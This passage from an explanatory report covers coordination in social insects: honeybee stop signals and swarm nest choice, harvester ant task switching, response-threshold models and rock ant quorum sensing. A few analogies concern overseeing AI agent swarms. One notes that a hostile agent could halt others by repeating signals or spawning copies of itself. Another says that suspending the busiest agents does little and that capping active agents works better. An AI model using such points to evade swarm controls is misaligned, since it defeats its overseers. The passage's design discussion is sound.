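Simulations also suggest that the repellent makes foraging more flexible. In example runs of one simulation, the food moved from one branch to the other after ten minutes. Ants with the repellent found the food on the new branch, while ants without it kept visiting the old one.

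### The honeybee stop signal

The evidence on stop signals that pass directly between individuals comes from honeybees, not ants. A honeybee that has found good food performs a waggle dance, a repeated run across the comb whose direction and length indicate where the food is. Other bees follow the dance and then fly to the food. To send a stop signal, a bee usually butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about 0.15 seconds.

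Nieh (2010), in *A Negative Feedback Signal That Is Triggered by Peril Curbs Honey Bee Recruitment*, investigated what triggers stop signals. When bees from other colonies came to a feeder and fights broke out, the study tracked 20 foragers that had been attacked, 20 that had attacked others and 20 that had fed undisturbed. Only the victims sent more stop signals afterward. Their average rose from 0.05 to 2.15 per visit to the hive, a 43-fold increase, though from a starting point close to zero. Victims also danced far less.

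To separate the effect of injury from that of smell, the assistants pinched foragers on the leg with forceps or exposed them to alarm scent from other bees' sting glands. Pinching raised stop signals 88-fold and cut the pinched bees' own dancing from 13.9 circuits per visit to 0.05. Alarm scent raised stop signals 14-fold but did not significantly change dancing.

When an attacked forager stops dancing, nestmates who weren't attacked may keep recruiting to the same dangerous place. Stop signals let her act on their dancing too, but this works well only if she signals the right dancers. Nieh trained bees to feeders north and south of the hive, gave each feeder its own scent, and had some of the foragers pinched. The pinched bees sent about five times as many signals to bees from their own feeder as to bees from the other. When both feeders had the same scent, this preference disappeared.

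The targeting was good but far from perfect. Bees from the sender's feeder received half of the 766 signals, though they made up only about 1% of the bees on the dance floor. Another 40% of the signals went to bees that had visited neither feeder. Nieh suggests that some senders may have missed their target or confused its smell, or that the signal means something else to those bees.

*Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* describes a single stop signal as unlikely to end a bee's dance, while many together reduce recruitment. This gives some protection against mistaken signals. In earlier playback experiments that Nieh describes, artificial vibrations of the comb shortened dances by 59% and reduced recruitment by 60%.

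The signal can also convey how bad the danger was. *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity* reports that in the Asian honeybee (*Apis cerana*), signals from bees attacked by a large hornet inhibited dancing to a different degree than signals from bees attacked by a small one. The dancers had met neither hornet, so the signals must have carried the difference.

### Scouts for rival nest sites

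Honeybees use the same signal to choose a home. In spring, several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and hang in a cluster while several hundred scouts search for a cavity. Scouts dance for the sites they have found. The bees settle on a site once its supporters reach a quorum, the number at which scouts begin preparing the others to fly.

Seeley and five colleagues (2011) took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They painted the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow, then recorded who sent stop signals to whom. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts for the rival box and 24 from scouts for their own. The researchers call this cross-inhibition, because each group suppresses the other's recruitment.

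After a swarm had chosen a site, scouts no longer preferentially signaled dancers for rival sites. Dancers received 185 signals from rival scouts and 210 from scouts for their own site, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts in each group. Seeley and colleagues interpret this as a general shutdown of recruitment that brings the scouts back to the cluster before it flies.

Two more swarms had only one box available. During the choice, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After the choice, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. Stop signals during the choice therefore came largely from rivalry between sites.

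In close-up recordings from other swarms, dancers stopped on average 36 seconds after first receiving a stop signal. Stop signals and stopping could both become more likely as a dance goes on, even if the signals don't cause dancers to stop, so Seeley and colleagues examined 109 more dances. Even in long dances, signals clustered in the last few circuits instead of building up from the middle, which supports the idea that signals end dances. The playback experiments are stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled the signals.

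An outside monitor would have trouble interpreting a count of stop signals, because a high count could mean danger at a food source, a contest between two good nest sites, or a swarm that has finished choosing a site. *Long-term trends in the honeybee 'whooping signal' revealed by automated detection* gives another possible cause, a surge of nectar, when a colony needs fewer foragers and more bees to unload them. The monitor would also need to know which bee sent each signal, which bee received it, and what each was doing.

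### Why mutual inhibition breaks a deadlock

Two equally good sites can leave a swarm stuck, with half its scouts committed to each. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse a model in which A and B are the shares of scouts committed to two sites and U is the share still uncommitted. For equal sites and without random noise, A changes as follows:

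dA/dt = γU + ρUA − αA − σAB

- γ is the rate at which uncommitted scouts find a site by themselves.
- ρ is the rate at which committed scouts recruit uncommitted ones by dancing.
- α is the rate at which scouts give up on a site without being stopped.
- σ is the rate at which stop signals from one side return the other side's scouts to the uncommitted group.

The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. Subtracting it shows what happens to a lead:

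d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − α)(A − B)

The stop signals cancel out because they remove scouts from both sides at the same rate, but they still affect the outcome by increasing U. A small lead grows if there are enough uncommitted scouts for recruitment to outpace giving up (ρU > α). Otherwise it shrinks and the swarm returns to an even split.

Without stop signals, a swarm split evenly between two sites always returns to that split after one site gains a chance lead. When the split is even and steady, as many scouts join each site as give up on it. Some of those who join find the site themselves, so recruitment alone adds fewer scouts than giving up removes, and ρU is less than α. Stop signals remove more scouts, so recruitment can exceed giving up while the totals hold steady. The even split then becomes unstable, and any chance lead grows until the swarm settles on one site.

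For example, if γ and ρ are both 2 and α is 0.5, a swarm without stop signals settles with about 8% of scouts uncommitted, well below the 25% at which ρU equals α. Raising σ to 8 would leave about 37% uncommitted at an even split, so a lead would grow. This happens once σ exceeds 4γρα/(ρ − α)², about 3.6 here.

This result depends on scouts stopping only dancers for rival sites. If they also stopped dancers for their own site, the bracket in the second equation would gain the term −σ(A + B), and every lead would shrink. Seeley and colleagues found the same: their model with indiscriminate stop signals stayed deadlocked between equal sites.

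A swarm needs fewer stop signals to break a tie between good sites, because scouts discover and recruit to better sites at higher rates (γ and ρ) and abandon them at a lower rate (α). If γ and ρ rise to 3 and α falls to 1/3, the stop-signal threshold drops from 3.6 to 1.7. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) draws the same conclusion for artificial groups. A swarm may therefore stay deadlocked between two poor sites at a signal rate that would settle a choice between two good ones. This can help the swarm, because uncommitted scouts keep searching and may find a better site. Pais and colleagues add that a swarm running out of time could force a choice by raising the signal rate.

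But stronger inhibition also increases the difference in quality that a swarm needs to tell two sites apart reliably, so a group that settles ties quickly may also settle on the slightly worse option. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) describes this as trading accuracy for stability.

The field trials showed which bees sent stop signals to which others. The claim that a swarm would stall without these signals comes from the models, and Seeley and colleagues did not test it by blocking the signals in a real swarm.

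### What false signals would cost

The three mechanisms differ in where the information comes from and how quickly it takes effect.

| | Crowding in black garden ants | No-entry scent in Pharaoh's ants | Stop signal in honeybees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ants already at the food or on the trail | Ants that mark the trail | Attacked foragers, or scouts for another site |
| Information | There is little room here | This branch has no food | This food source is dangerous, or another site has support |
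| Speed | Immediate for an ant that can't feed; minutes for the trail | Immediate at the fork, with effects for up to 78 minutes | About half a minute from the first signal to the end of a dance |

Ants are easier to fool with a fake crowd on the trail than at the food. On the trail, scented beads were enough to make ants lay less scent. But Wendt, Kleinhoelting and Czaczkes (2020), in *Negative feedback*, found that ants avoided food where nestmates were present but not food with dummy ants. In Grüter and colleagues' experiment, an ant left because it had failed to drink, and a decoy could cause that only by blocking the holes. By analogy, an agent that slows down because a server refuses its requests would be harder to fool than one that slows down because another agent reports that the server is busy.

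False crowding would also tend to correct itself. *Rapid up- and down-regulation of pheromone signalling due to trail crowding* (Czaczkes, Grueter and Ratnieks, 2014) reports that ants quickly raise or lower the amount of scent they lay as crowding changes. The main loss would be that fewer ants were recruited to a path that had room for them.

A no-entry mark on a good branch would do more harm. Ants cannot remove a scent once they have laid it, and those that turn back never reach the food, so they cannot discover the mistake. The error could last until the scent faded.

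A single false stop signal does little harm because a dancer usually needs several before she stops. But enough of them can stop a bee from dancing even when her own trips have gone well. Dong, Gu and colleagues (2023) found that stop signals can lower dopamine in a dancer's head and reduce her dancing even when she has had no bad experience at the food. Extra dopamine increased foraging in harvester ants, so dopamine may affect how readily both bees and ants continue a task.

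In Seeley and colleagues' close-up recordings, 40 bees sent 109 stop signals to 23 dancers, and a sender typically gave two or three in one contact. The recordings do not show whether dancers respond differently when repeated signals come from one bee rather than several. Honeybees in a colony have little to gain by deceiving one another, but agents with incompatible goals might. If agents added up the stop signals they received, one faulty or hostile agent could halt the others by repeating its signal. Counting each sender only once would prevent that, unless the agent could start copies of itself to send more signals.

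## Task switching: how workers change jobs without instructions

Contact rates and stop signals adjust how many insects do one job. A colony also has to divide its workers among several jobs and move them when a job becomes urgent. Outside the nest, red harvester ants forage, patrol, maintain the nest by carrying out soil and clearing the mound, and work on the midden, the colony's refuse pile. An ant that does one of these jobs today will probably do it again tomorrow. If it does switch, no other ant has told it to.

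### Toothpicks on the mound

In the 1980s Gordon began making extra work for harvester ants and watching what happened to the other jobs. Stanford Magazine's *life in the colonies* describes methods such as stacking toothpicks on the mound, blocking foraging trails and removing ants with tiny vacuums. More nest maintenance workers came out to clear the toothpicks away. At the same time fewer ants foraged, although the toothpicks didn't affect the food supply.

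The missing foragers probably weren't helping with the toothpicks, because foragers don't seem to switch to nest maintenance. In work published in 1989, Gordon followed which ants changed jobs. When a lot of food appeared, nest maintenance workers and patrollers became foragers, and they did not change back afterwards. When a colony needed more nest maintenance workers, they came from inside the nest and were probably younger ants. So the missing foragers had most likely stayed in the nest, which means that the amount of activity in one job affected ants in another.

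Because these switches go only one way, a colony can respond immediately to a glut of food, but it must then refill the other jobs with ants that have not yet worked outside. It can do this only while the queen keeps producing workers.

Workers of other species can switch back. *Family before work* reports that after experimenters rearranged small groups of red imported fire ants, workers took up new jobs in as little as five minutes. By the first observation, similar proportions were working in the nest and foraging, whatever they had done before. The experiment used only medium-sized workers, which may be more flexible than small or large ones. *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance* found that when a colony of a queenless ant species had too many foragers, those that had foraged least went back to nursing the young.

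Gordon argues in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* that "division of labour" is a misleading term because it implies that the cause of an ant's job lies within the ant. We would explain a rush-hour traffic jam by standard working hours rather than by each driver's personal story. A review of Gordon's book *Ants at Work* in American Scientist objects that Gordon attacked a position nobody held. Oster and Wilson, who developed the older theory of insect castes, knew that workers routinely switch jobs and defined a caste as ants that specialize for a prolonged period.

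This disagreement is partly about words, but it matters when a colony loses workers. If ants are largely interchangeable, others can take over a job with little loss. Gordon cites a study of 11 rock ant colonies by the biologist Anna Dornhaus, in which the most specialized ants were no more efficient at their jobs than less specialized ants. But a study of one honeybee colony suggests that workers are less interchangeable, since bees that had foraged for 9 to 11 days brought home larger loads than less experienced ones.

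### Beads that smell of work

If no ant gives orders, an ant needs another way to learn that it should change tasks. Greene and Gordon put glass beads into nests to test whether contact could provide this information without the other ant doing anything.

An ant's waxy coating contains about 25 hydrocarbons. One group of them, the n-alkanes, makes up a slightly larger share of the coating on patrollers and foragers, which work in the sun, than on nest maintenance workers. At the start of the foraging day, foragers wait inside for the patrollers to come back. According to Stanford University News Service's *Work stinks* (2003), Greene and Gordon caught the patrollers of nine mature colonies early in the morning, before they could return. Removing about 30 was enough to keep a colony from foraging.

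Half an hour later, the researchers began dropping beads three millimetres wide into the entrance, about one every ten seconds, until they had replaced the missing patrollers. Each bead carried roughly one patroller's worth of extract. Foragers touched the beads with their antennae, came out, and foraged for the rest of the day. Neither blank beads nor beads that smelled of nest maintenance workers brought them out. So the foragers were responding to the scent of a particular job, not just to any object or nestmate coming through the entrance.

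Greene and Gordon (2007), in *Interaction rate informs harvester ant task decisions*, varied how fast they added the beads and got the most foraging at one every ten seconds. When they added beads at that rate to colonies whose own patrollers were still coming home, foraging started an average of 17.9 minutes sooner than in colonies given blank beads, with a standard deviation of 19.7 minutes. A spread larger than the average suggests that the beads made little difference in some colonies, perhaps because the real patrollers had already supplied enough contacts.

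Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013), in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers’ Decisions to Leave*, found that contact with beads that smelled of both foragers and seeds affected waiting ants in the same way as contact with real foragers.

Contact also seems to affect the choice between jobs. Gordon and Mehdiabadi (1999), in *Encounter rate and task allocation in harvester ants*, found that ants doing other tasks were more likely to start midden work when they met midden workers at a high rate. Ants that had met more midden workers while away from the midden also spent longer working there. These are correlations, and an ant near the midden would both meet more midden workers and find more midden work.

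If the contacts do cause ants to join in, they create positive feedback, since each new midden worker adds to the encounters that recruit more. Ants must then have some other way to detect when a job has enough workers. One possible cue is the job itself, because finished work no longer attracts ants.

### Response thresholds

A response threshold is the level of stimulus at which an individual becomes likely to take up a task. The stimulus could be the smell of hungry larvae or the temperature of the nest. Parents of a crying baby can have different thresholds. If one gets up at the first whimper, the other, who would have got up after five minutes, rarely has to.

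Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg turned this into a model that biologists still use. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, which applies the same rule to human labour markets, gives the probability that an idle worker starts a task as

P = sⁿ / (sⁿ + θⁿ)

where s is the stimulus, θ is that worker's threshold and n sets how sharply the worker responds. When s equals θ, the probability is one half. The larger n is, the closer the rule comes to a switch that stays off below the threshold and on above it.

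With n = 2 and a stimulus of s = 10, an ant with a threshold of 5 starts the task with probability 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, and an ant with a threshold of 20 starts with probability 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. If the stimulus doubles to 20, the low-threshold ant's probability rises only to 0.94, but the high-threshold ant's rises to 0.5. The extra workers are therefore mostly high-threshold ants.

The stimulus grows while work is left undone and falls as ants do it:

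s(t+1) = s(t) + δ − α·N(t)

Here δ is how much demand grows in each step, N is the number of ants at work, and α is how much each one lowers the stimulus. This is negative feedback, because ants that take up the task reduce the stimulus that would have brought in more ants. Nobody needs to know how many are working.

### Why variation steadies a colony

Whether the feedback works smoothly depends on how much the ants' thresholds differ. Suppose that at each step, each of 100 ants works if the stimulus has reached its own threshold. Demand adds 2 to the stimulus per step and each working ant removes 0.1, so 20 working ants would hold the stimulus steady.

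If every ant has a threshold of 10, none of them work while the stimulus climbs from 0 to 8 in steps of 2. At 10, all 100 ants start at once and bring the stimulus down to 2. They all stop, and four steps later the stimulus is back at 10 and they all start again. On average 20 ants are working, but the actual number is always either 0 or 100.

If the thresholds are instead spread evenly from 0.2 to 20, ten ants work at a stimulus of 2. The stimulus still rises, but more slowly, and brings in more ants until it levels off at 4, with 20 ants working. Each rise in demand now brings in a few more ants, whereas identical thresholds would bring in none or all.

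Randomness can also do something to prevent a rush, even when all the ants have the same threshold. If all 100 ants have a threshold of 10 but follow the probability rule with n = 2, the group settles at a stimulus of 5, where each ant has a 20% chance of working. In this example, the number of ants working keeps swinging between too many and too few only when n is about 12 or more, which makes each ant behave almost like a switch. A rush therefore requires members that are alike and respond sharply, which fairly describes software copies that all run the same test on the same number. To prevent one, an engineer could give the copies different thresholds or add some randomness to their decisions.

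Different thresholds also produce specialists. In the second example, the 20 ants with the lowest thresholds do all the work every day while the other 80 stay idle. These 20 differ from the rest only in how much undone work they tolerate, though an observer might conclude that the colony had appointed them as experts.

Even genetically similar ants can differ like this. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the clonal raider ant (*Ooceraea biroi*), whose workers reproduce without mating and are nearly identical genetically. Some workers still did more of the defending than others, and the differences were greater in larger colonies. Li and colleagues think differences in threshold are the likely reason, but they inferred the thresholds from behaviour rather than measuring them separately.

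### Where thresholds fall short

*Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) reports a much harder test in the same species. The experiment used 120 colonies of 8 or 16 workers, with one larva per worker. Some colonies contained a single type of ant. Others were an even mix of two genotypes, of one-month-old and three-month-old workers, or of ordinary workers and a larger type with more egg-producing tissue.

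Cameras photographed each colony about every 400 seconds, and software recorded how widely each ant ranged. Ulrich and colleagues used this range as a stand-in for the ant's job, since nurses stay with the larvae and foragers don't. Range alone doesn't show whether an ant is foraging or taking out waste.

Before the experiment, they simulated colonies in which the two types differed only in their average threshold. The simulations gave three predictions:

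- Mixed colonies should show more division of labour than colonies of one type.
- The average ant should spend the same amount of time on each task in every colony.
- In a mixed colony, the two types should behave differently, with the more responsive type doing more of the work.

The prediction about averages follows from the stimulus equation. The stimulus stops changing only when α·N equals δ, so the number of ants at work settles at δ/α whatever their thresholds are. In the example above, the average was 2/0.1, or 20 ants, for both identical and varied thresholds. Thresholds determine which ants work and how much work piles up before they start, but not how much work gets done.

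All three predictions failed in at least some colonies. Colonies of one genotype stayed closer to the nest than colonies of the other, and young colonies stayed closer than old ones, although the average distance should have been the same in every colony. Mixing the two body types made them behave more differently, as predicted, but mixing ages had no detectable effect on the difference between young and old workers, and mixing genotypes made the two genotypes behave more alike. Mixing genotypes also did not consistently increase division of labour.

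Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce all of these patterns once they also let the types differ in efficiency and the larvae differ in how much work they demand. Differences in efficiency can make two types behave more alike. Suppose one type lowers the stimulus by 0.2 per ant and the other by 0.1, and demand again grows by 2 per step. A colony of 100 efficient ants needs 10 of them at work, and a colony of 100 inefficient ants needs 20. In an evenly mixed colony with equal thresholds, both types respond to the same stimulus, so about 13% of each will be working. The efficient ants now work more than they did on their own, and the inefficient ones work less. This can happen without any interaction between the ants, although an observer might think they were imitating each other.

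This explanation is good but has not yet been tested. Ulrich and colleagues chose values for efficiency and demand that gave the right patterns, but did not measure either in the ants. A model with more adjustable quantities will usually fit more results, so there is stronger evidence that the simpler model fails than that the larger one is right. Anyone who wants to predict how a group will divide its work should measure how fast its members work as well as when they start.

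### The cost of finding out where work is

According to *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, most versions of the threshold model also assume that the stimuli are well mixed, so that any worker can sense any task. This is reasonable for the temperature of a nest, but less so for a hole in a distant wall, because an ant may have to walk there to discover it.

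In *Costs of task allocation with local feedback*, Radeva, Dornhaus and colleagues (2017) calculated the effect of this difference. In their model, identical workers choose tasks in rounds and learn at the end of each round whether they were needed. If a task needs five workers and eight turn up, three learn that they were surplus and try another task in the next round. Radeva and colleagues compared workers that pick the next task without knowing which tasks are short of workers, workers that do know, and workers that are also more likely to choose the tasks with the largest shortages.

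The table gives their upper limits on the number of rounds until every task has enough workers, with values chosen to resemble real colonies.

| Situation | Blind choice | Can tell which tasks need workers | Favours the largest shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybees under attack by a predator | 708 | 10 | 6 |
| Honeybees after a change in foraging conditions | 407 | 10 | 5 |
| Bumblebees | 167 | 8 | 5 |
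| Rock ants moving after their nest breaks | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Rock ants after a change in foraging conditions | 43 | 4 | 3 |

If each round of task choices takes a minute, honeybees that choose without sensing which tasks need workers could take almost 12 hours to organize their defence, while bees that sense the need could do it in ten minutes or less. These are upper limits for the worst starting point, so a typical colony would be faster. Nobody knows how long a round lasts in a real colony, and nobody has measured how many more workers a colony has than its work requires.

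For blind choice, the figures in the table come from

rounds = 8 × (T/c) × ln(M/p)

where T is the number of tasks, c is the number of workers divided by the number the work requires, M is the number of workers missing at the start, and p is the accepted chance of failure. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the time. The shortage matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. With p at 0.05, a shortage of 5,000 workers takes only two and a half times as long to fill as a shortage of five.

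Colony size does not appear in the formula. Radeva and colleagues had not expected this, since computer scientists usually find that problems get harder as a group grows. If the work grows in proportion to the workers, a large colony can reallocate them about as quickly as a small one. But the model leaves out anything that might change with size, such as crowding or the time to cross the nest. It also assumes that all workers are equally good at everything. When they are not, matching each worker to the right job becomes extremely hard.

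Wrong information can also leave work unfinished. For the best-informed workers, Radeva and colleagues let up to z workers per round get the wrong answer about whether they were needed on their task. The colony could then no longer guarantee that it would finish all the work, and up to z units might remain.

### Idle ants as a reserve

Because c is in the denominator, doubling the number of workers for the same work halves the number of rounds. Suppose one task out of ten still needs one more ant. A single unemployed ant trying tasks at random has a 10% chance of finding the right one each round and needs ten rounds on average. With five unemployed ants, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 41% per round, and the average wait drops to about two and a half rounds. Workers that can already tell which tasks are short of workers benefit less from extra workers, and a small surplus hardly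 helps them.

This may be one reason why so many social insects do nothing. *Explaining workers' inactivity in social colonies from first principles* notes that more than half of a colony's workers can be inactive at once. The usual explanation is that they are a reserve for emergencies, but Radeva and colleagues list others, including that the workers are resting, immature or saving themselves to lay their own eggs.

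In *Who needs 'lazy' workers* (2017), Charbonneau, Dornhaus and a colleague tested whether inactive workers serve as a reserve in the rock ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*. When they removed the most active 20% of a colony's workers, its overall activity recovered within a week and was still at that level after two. Most of the newly busy workers had previously been inactive or had wandered around without a clear task. When the experimenters removed inactive ants instead, the colony did not replace them. A colony that has drawn on its reserve would therefore presumably have fewer idle workers available after a second loss.

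Earlier tests of the reserve idea, which either removed active workers or added work, had failed to support it. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* describes bumblebee experiments that also went against it. The experimenters removed the most active bees and then increased the need for defence or for regulating the nest's temperature. The idle bees stayed idle, and bees that were already active worked harder. The rock ants had up to a week to recover, and a reserve that takes days to mobilize would be of little use against a predator. As of 2023, no one had quantified how much a colony gains from keeping such a reserve.

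A reserve of idle workers who can step in makes a group harder to slow down. In the example of 100 ants with varied thresholds, removing the 20 that do all the work causes the stimulus to rise from 4 to 8, at which point the next 20 take over. If every ant's threshold is doubled instead, activity dips and the backlog grows until 20 ants are working again. Once activity recovers, a count of active workers would look normal in either case, although twice as much work would be waiting. Halving the rate at which new work arrives does reduce activity, from 20 ants to 10.

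Suspending the busiest agents in a swarm might therefore achieve very little if idle agents pick up their work. Limiting the supply of new tasks, or setting a hard cap on how many agents may work at once, would be more reliable.

Removing ants can still have a large effect if their return sets off the activity. Taking away about 30 patrollers, only 0.3% of a harvester ant colony of 10,000, kept the foragers inside the nest. *How patrollers set foraging direction in harvester ants* (Greene and Gordon, 2007) describes a colony's 30 to 50 patrollers as gatekeepers for thousands of foragers. When patrollers could not reach the part of the mound that led to a trail, fewer foragers used that trail. Adding extract from a patroller's Dufour's gland, a scent gland in the abdomen, restored foraging in that direction.

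In the same experiments, most foragers that had no patrollers to guide them went in the direction they had used the day before, so habit can replace at least part of the missing signal.

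## Rock ants: measuring a group by counting encounters

Red harvester ants respond to how often they meet other ants, without having to judge how many are doing a job. But when a rock ant colony moves to a new nest, each scout has to judge whether enough nestmates have gathered there, even though it touches only a few of them. A person monitoring an agent swarm has a similar problem if nobody keeps a complete list of its members.

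### How a colony moves

Colonies of the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* live in small cavities and look for a new one when their nest is damaged. *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* (Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter, 2002) reports that only about a third of the workers ever recruit others to a new site. A scout that approves of a site goes home and leads a single nestmate there, in what biologists call a tandem run. The follower learns the way and may start recruiting too.

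Once a quorum of nestmates is present at the new site, scouts switch from tandem runs to carrying ants over from the old nest. Carrying brings in ants three times as fast as tandem runs, and it moves the passive majority of the colony. The few remaining tandem runs go the other way, leading recruiters back to the old nest to help carry.

Few scouts visit more than one site, so most can't compare sites. In Pratt and colleagues' model, the quorum helps the colony choose well anyway, because the mass move starts only after enough scouts have separately approved the site.

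Suppose ten scouts inspect a poor site and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least two approve is 62%, but the chance that at least five do is only 3%. If each scout has an 80% chance of approving a good site, a colony with a quorum of five would still accept that site 99% of the time, but one with a quorum of eight would reject it about a third of the time.

This protection depends on scouts making their mistakes independently. If all ten made the same mistakes, the poor site would pass 20% of the time whatever the quorum. LLM agents that run on the same model may well share mistakes, so five approvals from them could be little better evidence than one.

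### What a scout measures

A scout could in principle judge how crowded a site is by smell, sight or touch. Pratt (2005), in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, tested touch by separating scouts from the nestmates at a crowded site with a mesh that odours could pass through. The scouts led tandem runs, as they would to an empty nest.

Pratt also made the new nest smaller, which raised the encounter rate without adding ants. Scouts then began carrying when fewer nestmates were present. They switched to carrying at the same encounter rate in small and large nests, which is good evidence that they respond to the rate rather than the number of ants. Another of Pratt's studies, *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, found that a related species also needs direct contact to detect a quorum.

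The result held whether Pratt measured the encounter rate as an average over the whole visit or by the time until the first encounter, so we can't tell which measure the ants use. Using the time until the first encounter would be quicker but much less reliable. If encounters come at random every ten seconds on average, about 10% of first encounters happen within one second and about 14% take more than 20 seconds.

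After a scout started carrying nestmates, its visits became about two minutes shorter. Pratt suggests that a scout needs about two minutes to detect a quorum. The estimate is indirect, since a scout that has decided might leave sooner for other reasons.

The scouts also stop checking a site once they start carrying nestmates to it. In Pratt's experiments, they kept carrying even after he had emptied the site. *Flexibility of collective decision making during house hunting in Temnothorax ants* (2015) similarly reports that ants leading tandem runs kept assessing a site's quality and often gave up on the site when it got worse, while ants that were already carrying were more likely to continue. Full commitment probably helps a colony finish its move without splitting, but a monitor that stopped measuring after raising an alarm would not detect that the alarm was false.

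### Speed, accuracy and the size of the quorum

Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015), in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, recorded quorums of 4 to 18 ants in colonies of 24 to 92 workers. Larger colonies tended to use larger quorums. *Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (2006) reports that when experimenters split colonies, the smaller colonies kept the same ratio of quorum to colony size. The ants can't get the size of their colony from the encounter rate at the new site, so they must get it elsewhere, perhaps from the encounter rate in the old nest.

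Quorums also depend on how urgent the move is. In an experiment that Franks and other colleagues published in 2003, colonies in harsh conditions used lower quorums, moved faster and made more mistakes than colonies in benign conditions. A low quorum fills sooner because fewer scouts have to find and approve the site, but it also makes the colony more likely to accept a poor site, as in the example with ten scouts. *Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) argues that animal groups can adjust this trade-off and still choose one option together, as long as each member's response rises sharply once enough others have joined.

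Ant colonies sometimes spend as long on easy choices as on hard ones. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, colonies chose the better nest more reliably when the nests differed more, but took about the same time in every test. One explanation is that waiting is too risky for a colony without a good nest.

A quorum can also average out changes over time. Franks and colleagues gave colonies a choice between a constantly mediocre nest and one that switched between good and poor in ten-minute cycles. They made the changing nest good by covering its roof with a red filter, which makes the inside dark to an ant, and poor by removing the filter. In 44 of 60 trials, a colony reached a quorum at one of the nests within three hours. Those colonies chose the changing nest 81% of the time when it was good for three quarters of each cycle, 48% when it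 was good for half and 33% when it was good for a quarter. Only the difference between 81% and 33% was statistically significant.

Ants gathered in the nest while it was dark and left when it was bright, so the number inside at any moment roughly reflected the nest's recent average quality, without any ant having to remember how it had varied.

### How accurate an encounter count can be

Counting encounters gives a noisy estimate of how crowded an area is, because two ants that have just met are still close together and likely to meet again. In *Ant-Inspired Density Estimation via Random Walks* (2016), Musco, Su and Lynch calculated how much these repeat encounters affect the estimate's accuracy.

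In the model, each agent starts on a random square of a large grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. At every step it moves at random to one of the four neighbouring squares and counts the other agents there. After t steps it divides its total count by t to estimate the density. Agents can't recognize one another, so they count the same agent again each time they meet it.

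This estimate is exactly right on average. At any step, each of the n other agents is equally likely to be on any of the A squares, so the expected number of others on an agent's own square is n/A, which is the density. Repeated meetings make the estimate less reliable but don't change its average.

Musco and colleagues proved that on a grid they make it only slightly less reliable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error ε satisfies

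ε ≤ c₁ · √( log(1/δ) / (t·d) ) · log(2t)

- d is the density, the number of other agents per square.
- t is the number of steps, which must not exceed the number of squares.
- δ is the accepted chance of a larger error.
- c₁ is a fixed constant. The theorem doesn't give its value, so it tells us how the error changes with t and d but not how large it is in a particular case.

The product t·d is the expected number of encounters, so an agent needs roughly four times as many encounters to halve its error. The last factor, log(2t), would disappear if all encounters were independent. It grows slowly, less than doubling between 1,000 steps and a million.

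The theorem describes one agent, but for every agent to have a good estimate at once, the number of steps has to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size.

### Why meeting the same neighbour again costs little

After two agents meet on a grid, they can wander off in two dimensions and are soon many squares apart. Musco and colleagues show that the chance of their being on the same square again m steps later falls roughly as 1/(m + 1). Over a long walk, the sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Most repeat meetings therefore happen soon after the first, and the two agents then move on to meet others.

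On a ring, agents can move only left or right, so nearby agents separate slowly. The chance that two agents meet again m steps after a meeting falls only as 1/√(m + 1), and the total number of repeat meetings grows as the square root of time.

At a density of 0.1, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has 100 encounters on average. If these were independent, the count would typically vary by √100, or 10, so about two estimates in three would be within 10% of the true value.

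With repeat meetings, the typical error on a very large grid is approximately

√( (1 + 2R) / (t·d) )

where R is the average number of times an agent meets the same neighbour again, during the rest of the walk, after any one encounter. For 1,000 steps on a grid, R is about 1.9, which raises the typical error from 10% to 22%. The agent's 100 encounters are then worth only about 20 independent ones. After 10,000 steps, R has grown only to 2.7.

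The same formula gives the following figures for other spaces, again at a density of 0.1.

| Where the agents move | R after 1,000 steps | Typical error after 1,000 steps | Steps needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere at random, each step | 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Three-dimensional grid | 0.5 | 14% | 2,000 |
| Flat grid | 1.9 | 22% | 6,000 |
| Ring | 23 | 68% | 2.3 million |

Every row has the same number of agents per location, and only the paths open to them differ. Musco and colleagues found that expanders, networks with many links between their parts, behave much like the first row. In a network shaped like a chain, an agent could count for a very long time and still have information only about its neighbours.

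Low densities are harder to estimate. With 0.01 agents per square, an agent taking 1,000 steps on a flat grid has only ten encounters, and the typical error is about 70%. A rock ant has an easier task, since it only has to tell whether the density is above some level and can ignore exact differences between nearly empty sites. Real ants don't walk quite at random. Musco and colleagues cite one study in which a random walk predicted encounter rates well and others in which ants met less often than it predicted.

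### When contacts stop tracking numbers

A count of encounters measures density, so estimating the number of members also requires knowing the area. An agent that meets another every ten steps could be one of ten on 100 squares or one of 1,000 on 10,000 squares. Pratt's scouts could confuse density with number, since they acted as if more ants were present when the nest was smaller.

For robots or animals that move continuously, speed and detection range matter too. *A Kinetic Theory of Encounter-Based Information Propagation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the rate at which any two robots meet as

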